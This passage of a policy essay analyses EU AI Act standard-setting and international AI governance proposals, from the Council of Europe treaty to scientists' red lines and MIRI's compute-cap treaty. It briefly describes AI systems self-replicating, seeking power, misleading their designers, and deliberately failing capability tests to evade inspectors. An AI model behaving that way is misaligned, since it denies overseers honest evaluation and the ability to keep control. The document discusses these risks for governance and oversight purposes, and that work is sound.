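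The Commission and the member states endorsed the code as an adequate way to comply. The Commission said it would mainly check whether signatories follow the code. Companies that have not signed must show their compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information. But the code creates no presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards can do that, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Its power to enforce the rules for these models began only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well signatories have kept their promises.

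| | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models |
| Writers | Experts whom national bodies appoint | Independent chairs, with written comments from participants |
| Approval | Vote of national bodies, then the Commission | The Commission and member states |
| Time taken | 41 months from the first request to the first standard with legal effect | Nine months from the opening meeting to the final text |
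| Legal effect | Presumption of compliance | A recognised way to show compliance |
| Access to drafts | Usually for sale | Free online |

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. The Commission responded by citing the committee's own survey from that spring, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

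Neither count is reliable. The survey had 146 replies from 195 eligible people. If 74 of those who replied came from outside industry, the true share among all 195 could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on how many of the 49 who didn't reply also did. The categories may also differ, because a freelance consultant might count as independent in the survey but as industry in the other count.

Outsiders cannot settle the question because the membership is secret. The committee's internal platform lists only one affiliation for each expert, the national body that appointed them. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting, yet the committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what, or whom they work for, without consent.

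In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the standards committee's minutes and its experts' affiliations, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that experts in those groups must have no conflict of interest, and that applying this rule to the standards committee would exclude companies that sell AI and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a fair objection to banning company experts, but publishing their employers' names would not exclude them.

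On 25 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration, according to the case record (European Ombudsman, 2026). She still wants more openness, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published two days later.

Consumers, trade unions and environmental groups have official representatives who can observe committees, work as experts in drafting groups, and attach opinions to drafts for all voters to see (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). Small businesses also have an official representative, whose organisation leads the working group drafting the standards on risk and quality management. None of these bodies has a vote, and money also limits what they can do. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) an average of about €366,000 a year for its work on standards in all fields,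 including AI.

### The cost of access

Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they need to read it first. DIN, the German standards body, sells its draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) in German and English from €173.40. That price would matter little to a large company but might matter to a small charity, especially as following the whole scheme would require several standards.

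In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the disclosure of harmonised standards to two non-profit organisations, finding an "overriding public interest" (Euronews, 2024). In the Commission's view, the ruling covers a standard only after the *Official Journal* cites it. The *Journal* has cited EN 18286 but none of the other AI drafts. The Commission also refuses to release minutes and working papers, arguing that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to such papers.

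Standards bodies get part of their income from selling standards, so free access would require somebody else to pay. But people can influence a standard only while it is a draft, when their right to see it is weakest.

### Should engineers settle questions of rights?

The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups in EU law-making, thinks standards should be limited to technical matters. Its paper *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* says they must not interfere with workers' rights, working conditions or collective bargaining. That limit is hard to apply under the AI Act, because the Act's requirements cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

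Product safety assessments usually multiply the chance of a harm by its severity. This works reasonably well for a saw that might cut someone's hand. A court considering a fundamental right asks other questions, such as whether the interference has a legal basis and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. If hiring software unlawfully rejects an applicant because of a disability, the rejection is unlawful even if the software rarely does this. The risk management draft includes an annex on setting criteria for interferences with rights, apparently to address this difficulty, but the annex is only guidance.

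Defenders can reply that the standard does not replace other law, so a rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination even if the software meets the standard. Somebody also has to turn a right into a test, and engineers know how to measure an error rate. They have less claim to decide how large a gap between men and women is tolerable. The current draft instead leaves that decision to the company that sells the software, which is harder to defend than leaving it to engineers. A legislature or an equality authority could set limits for particular uses, as governments do with radiation doses, and leave measurement methods to the standards.

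### Speed and expertise

The Commission justifies the system by the need for expertise. Turning legal duties into specifications takes highly technical skills, most of which are in industry, and the companies that will use the standards know what is practical. This is a strong reason to include company experts, but a weaker basis for deciding how many there should be.

Supporters of standards also argue that engineers can update a specification faster than a parliament can amend a law. So far the AI Act has not supported this argument, since the EU amended the law before the committee had finished most of the standards. Broad participation, which critics want more of, causes some of the delay because each extra group submits comments that the experts must answer.

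The code of practice was drafted much faster, but it covered a few dozen companies at most and the chairs did not need to win a vote. The same method would be harder to use for thousands of very different high-risk systems.

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission could write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

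## AI: lawyers' draft conventions and scientists' statements

The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell or use AI in Europe. Worldwide, states have agreed on one AI treaty, which is not yet in force, and several declarations. None of these texts limits how powerful a system a company may build. Lawyers and scientists have proposed their own rules, and some research groups have drafted treaties that would stop companies from developing more powerful systems.

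### The treaty and its exemptions

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. According to the Council of Europe, its 46 member states negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan and Israel. Another 68 people from civil society, academia and industry took part, but governments controlled the wording. In 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected that the drafting group had shut out civil society (*Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

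Members of the convention must make sure AI systems comply with principles such as equality, privacy and accountability. Users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and people affected by a decision must get enough information to challenge it. Members must also assess risks to human rights and democracy, and their authorities must be able to ban or suspend particular uses.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the EU and 20 states as signatories. China, India and Russia are not among them, and neither is any African country. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). Eunews reported that the convention needs five ratifications to come into force, including at least three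 from Council of Europe members. Three more signatories therefore have to ratify, and at least two of them must be members because the EU is not.

The treaty lets states either apply its rules directly to private companies or take "other measures" towards the same ends. Norway chose the first option when it signed, Ukraine chose the second, and the EU will apply the rules through the AI Act.

The exemptions matter more for the most capable systems. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a company trained a model that could find security flaws better than any human expert, and used it only inside its own laboratory, the convention would probably not apply until the company tested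 the model on the public or released it.

### The UN's panel and the Manchester Compact

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU at Bletchley Park in England, acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments.

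The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members who serve as individuals, so it is a professional body in the sense used here. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also led a drafting group for the EU's code of practice, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. When the panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). The panel will not propose a rule to prevent that harm, because the General Assembly did not ask it for one. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political", and UNRIC's *AI explained* (2026), a guide from the UN's information office, also calls the panel's role scientific rather than regulatory.

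Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the attendance as more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging:

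- AI has great promise and wide-ranging risks.
- Countries differ widely in computing power, data and skills, and need investment and cooperation to close the gap.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these points commits a government to a rule for the most capable systems. Any such rule would mainly affect the United States and China, which hold about 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* found the two countries drifting further apart over the same summer. The Global Dialogue's next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

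Britain has proposed the most specific agenda. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four "guardrails":

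1. AI does what people want, and they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in".
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

These aims impose no duties, since Burnham has not yet proposed which systems the guardrails would cover or what would happen to a developer who ignored them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The institute told Burnham in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace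 human control, calls for global action* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want the international agreement before they introduce a domestic AI law.

The institute's staff work for the government, so its standards will be an official draft. If the G20 takes them up, private bodies will have missed the chance to write the first text. For now, states have no agreed answer to several questions about the most capable systems:

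- How dangerous must a system be before its developer has to stop training it or keep it from the public?
- May AI systems design their successors, and under whose supervision?
- Who outside the company may test a system, and what happens if it fails?
- How could one state check that another is keeping its promises?

### Lawyers: a committee, an institute and a draft

The International Law Association approved a Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Technology Law on 18 May 2025. The Centre for International Law's *ILA Executive Council approves new ILA Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the committee has a four-year mandate and is to produce "actionable guidelines and model instruments", which would be private drafts. Jon Truby, a researcher at the centre, chairs the committee. Its five areas of study are global norms, human rights, cross-border accountability, laws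 for particular sectors, and sustainable and ethical development. None is devoted to the most capable systems, although the work on global norms and cross-border accountability could include them.

The committee has not published a draft. At the association's Vienna conference, it held a 90-minute open session on 18 August 2026, in which each of the five sub-committees had ten minutes to report on its work (Centre for International Law's *ILA Biennial Conference 2026 Vienna*). The International Law Association's *82nd Biennial International Law Conference Vienna 2026* lists 18 other committees and two study groups in its table of reports and resolutions. The AI committee, which was meeting for the first time, is not listed. Its mandate ends in 2029, so unless the association extends it, the 2028 conference will be the only one at which the association can adopt a model instrument from the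 committee.

If the committee does write a text, several members could take it to governments. Zoltán Turbék, a former Hungarian diplomat, contributed to the Council of Europe's convention and to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Cecilia Silberberg is a serving Argentine diplomat at the UN in Vienna. Ahmed Al-Sulaiti, one of the two co-rapporteurs, ran Qatar's office at the World Trade Organization until 2025. The committee has contacts and possible forums but no text, whereas the air lawyers of 1913 had several texts ready but no official talks in which to use them.

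The International Bar Association, which represents practising lawyers, has supported the states' treaty instead of writing its own. On 2 October 2024, four weeks after signing began, it endorsed the Council of Europe's convention (International Bar Association's *The IBA is the first association of legal practitioners* (2024)). Its president asked lawyers around the world to seek the treaty's "rapid adoption and implementation". The endorsement came too late to affect the wording, and it does not seem to have sped up ratification, as there have been two ratifications in more than two years.

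In June 2026 the International Bar Association opened an AI Institute under Farzana Dudhwala, who had worked on AI policy for the British government and then for Meta. The institute is meant to contribute legal expertise to existing international forums and to bring in countries that have had little say (International Bar Association's *IBA launches its Artificial Intelligence Institute to advance responsible AI governance* (2026)). The association announced no plan to draft rules.

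The only complete draft convention by a convened expert group came from Munich. More than 50 experts met there on 16 July 2024 at a summit organised by the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence and the foundation Globethics. The organisers put the resulting text online for comment until the end of that year. According to the institute's *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* (2024), the draft defines AI systems, their lifecycle and data, lists prohibited uses, and identifies areas of life crucial for human rights.

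*Promoting and advancing human rights in global AI ecosystems* (2026), a white paper by Globethics and an African partner, makes the case for the draft. It argues that existing rules are fragmented, unevenly enforced and mostly Western. It calls for a treaty guaranteeing people the right to opt out of AI, to have their personal data erased (the "right to be forgotten"), to get an explanation and to obtain a remedy, with particular protection for indigenous peoples and other marginalised groups. The rights to an explanation and a remedy overlap with the Council of Europe's convention, and EU data protection law already includes the right to be forgotten.

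The Munich draft came too late to influence the Council of Europe's treaty, adopted in May 2024, two months before the summit. Its drafters hoped instead to bring it to the UN Human Rights Council in 2025. The 2026 white paper still called for the Human Rights Council to begin discussions, and no government appears to have sponsored the text. African governments that distrust European rules might be the most likely sponsors.

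### Scientists: principles, red lines and warnings

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers, lawyers and company leaders to Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. Thousands of people later signed them, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

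The best-known series of scientific meetings since then has brought together researchers from China and Western countries. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023, and the second took place in Beijing in March 2024. The participants there, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, agreed on five "red lines". No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval;
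- take actions that unduly increase its own power or influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

At their Venice meeting in September 2024, the scientists also asked states to agree on registering models, reporting incidents and planning for emergencies.

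The Beijing list is the closest that scientists as a group have come to writing operative rules, but a regulator would still have to settle many questions. Suppose a company lets an AI system write and test improvements to its own training code. If an engineer approves each change, the company probably complies with the first line. It's less clear whether it complies if a manager approves a month of work in advance and the system makes a thousand changes. The line also concerns what a system is "able" to do, so a company could cross it even if the system never copies itself. Inspectors would need a reliable test of that ability to enforce the line, and the model might recognise the test and deliberately fail it.

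In other texts, scientists mainly express concern or ask somebody else to write a rule. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. More than 100 people from 11 countries helped prepare the Singapore Consensus of 2025, which sets out priorities for safety research. Over 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The table gives the most specific commitment in each text.

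| Text | Most specific commitment | What it leaves open | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Self-improving systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures" | Which measures, and who checks them | General principle |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | The risk "should be a global priority" | Any particular action | Statement of concern |
| Beijing red lines, 2024 | No system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | What counts as approval, and penalties | Draft rule |
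| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | None | Duties of any kind | Research agenda |
| Call for red lines, 2025 | Governments to agree red lines "by the end of 2026" | The red lines themselves | Demand for a rule |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | No development without "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" | Who decides that these exist | Demand for a conditional ban |

The two conditions in the superintelligence statement closely resemble those that the genome-editing summit set in 2015 and have the same weakness. But most of the scientists who could edit embryos accepted the 2015 conditions, whereas the superintelligence statement is directed at companies competing to build the technology. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had already asked these laboratories in an open letter to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model,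 for at least six months, but none did.

### Official uptake of the scientists' texts

The clearest official response to the Asilomar AI Principles came from California, whose legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution that created no legal duties. Burnham's 2026 warning about self-improving AI resembles the twenty-second principle, but his office attributes it to briefings from the AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies. One of them was Hassabis, who signed the principles in 2017, so the principle may have influenced the warning indirectly. It is just as likely that Hassabis was describing what he now sees in his own laboratory.

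The Beijing red lines appeared two months before a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Governments at the summit agreed to work on shared thresholds. The idea probably reached Seoul through the companies and the British officials who had started the series of summits, though the timing would also allow for influence from the Beijing statement. Anthropic had published a policy built on similar thresholds in September 2023, before the scientists met in Beijing, and other companies had followed.

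The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has at least adopted the phrase "red lines", naming them as one of four priorities at the Geneva dialogue, alongside safety, capacity and transparency (IISD). Two days later, campaigners, officials and academics met at the Global Network Initiative's event *Governing AI Together* (2026) to discuss how to follow up the dialogue. The programme included a session on red lines with the UN's human rights office. Ressa, who had announced the 2025 call, was by then co-chair of the UN panel. Her position is a promising route for the call, although the panel's mandate prevents her from using its reports to propose rules.

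Guterres may have taken the phrase from the call, but scientists had already used it in Beijing. The Council of Europe also uses it for the bans its convention allows. The signatories' deadline of 31 December 2026 is less than four weeks away, and governments have not opened negotiations on a list.

Bengio is the strongest personal link between the scientists' texts and official ones. He took part in the Beijing meeting, helped write the Singapore Consensus and signed the 2025 call. His role in the EU's code of practice also put him in a good position to get loss of control onto its list of mandatory risks, though the drafters would probably have covered it without him because the AI Act's preamble already mentioned it.

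### A draft treaty that would cap AI training

Several research and campaign groups have proposed treaties on advanced AI. An open letter in October 2023 asked for worldwide limits on computing power for training, a joint safety laboratory and an international commission to monitor compliance. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless development stops, published a much more detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Under its terms, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until development could proceed safely, while people went on using existing AI.

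The central article limits training by counting computing operations. Its rules are:

1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
2. Nobody may put more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations into post-training, which means further training of a finished model.
3. Anyone who plans to use more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations for training, or 10<sup>21</sup> for post-training, must declare it first and accept monitoring.
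4. Smaller training runs need no permission.

The ban starts at a tenth of the training computation at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so a company could still train a model of that size under supervision. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, some 20 times the limit, so no company could legally train another model of that size.

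A second article makes the limits enforceable by controlling chips. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. One H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. An unregistered cluster of that size would therefore be a modest danger, but one with 1,600 chips could reach the banned level in a week.

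Verification is the most obvious difficulty. A government could hide chips it had bought before the treaty, or split a training run among many small sites. Researchers also keep finding ways to get better results from the same number of operations, so a model trained just under the limit in 2030 could be far more capable than one trained there in 2025.

Scher and colleagues reply that very few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so inspectors could trace new chips from the factory. For older chips, they rely on inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. To deal with better methods, they would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They acknowledge that new methods could still weaken the agreement.

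The case for tracing chips is fairly strong. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways for states to check on large-scale AI work, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. They also warned that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the necessary tools. Their study covered projects that use thousands of chips, so it offers little evidence about small sites. The research ban looks much harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics that one person keeps at home. The ban would also make some ordinary computer science a crime, whereas the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments did not criminalize research.

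The other main objection is that the United States and China, whose agreement matters most, have the least reason to give it. Each would give up the chance of a military and commercial lead and would have to trust the other not to train models in secret. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody could control a superintelligence, so the country that built one first would gain nothing. On that view, both governments are better off if both stop. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

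Their argument depends on what leaders believe about the danger. A president sure that superintelligence would kill everyone would have good reason to sign, but one who saw a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and otherwise a decisive advantage for the winner, might prefer to race. Evidence could change that president's mind, and governments are taking the danger more seriously than they did in 2023. But Burnham's guardrails do not include a cap on training, and no government appears to have taken up MIRI's draft.

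The draft also has a legal problem with states that do not join. It would allow members to act against anyone who came close to building superintelligence, as a last resort by sabotaging or attacking their facilities. States outside the treaty would not have agreed to this, and the UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Members could argue that a data centre training a superintelligence was an imminent attack on them, but international courts have read self-defence much more narrowly. They could instead ask the Security Council to authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto this.
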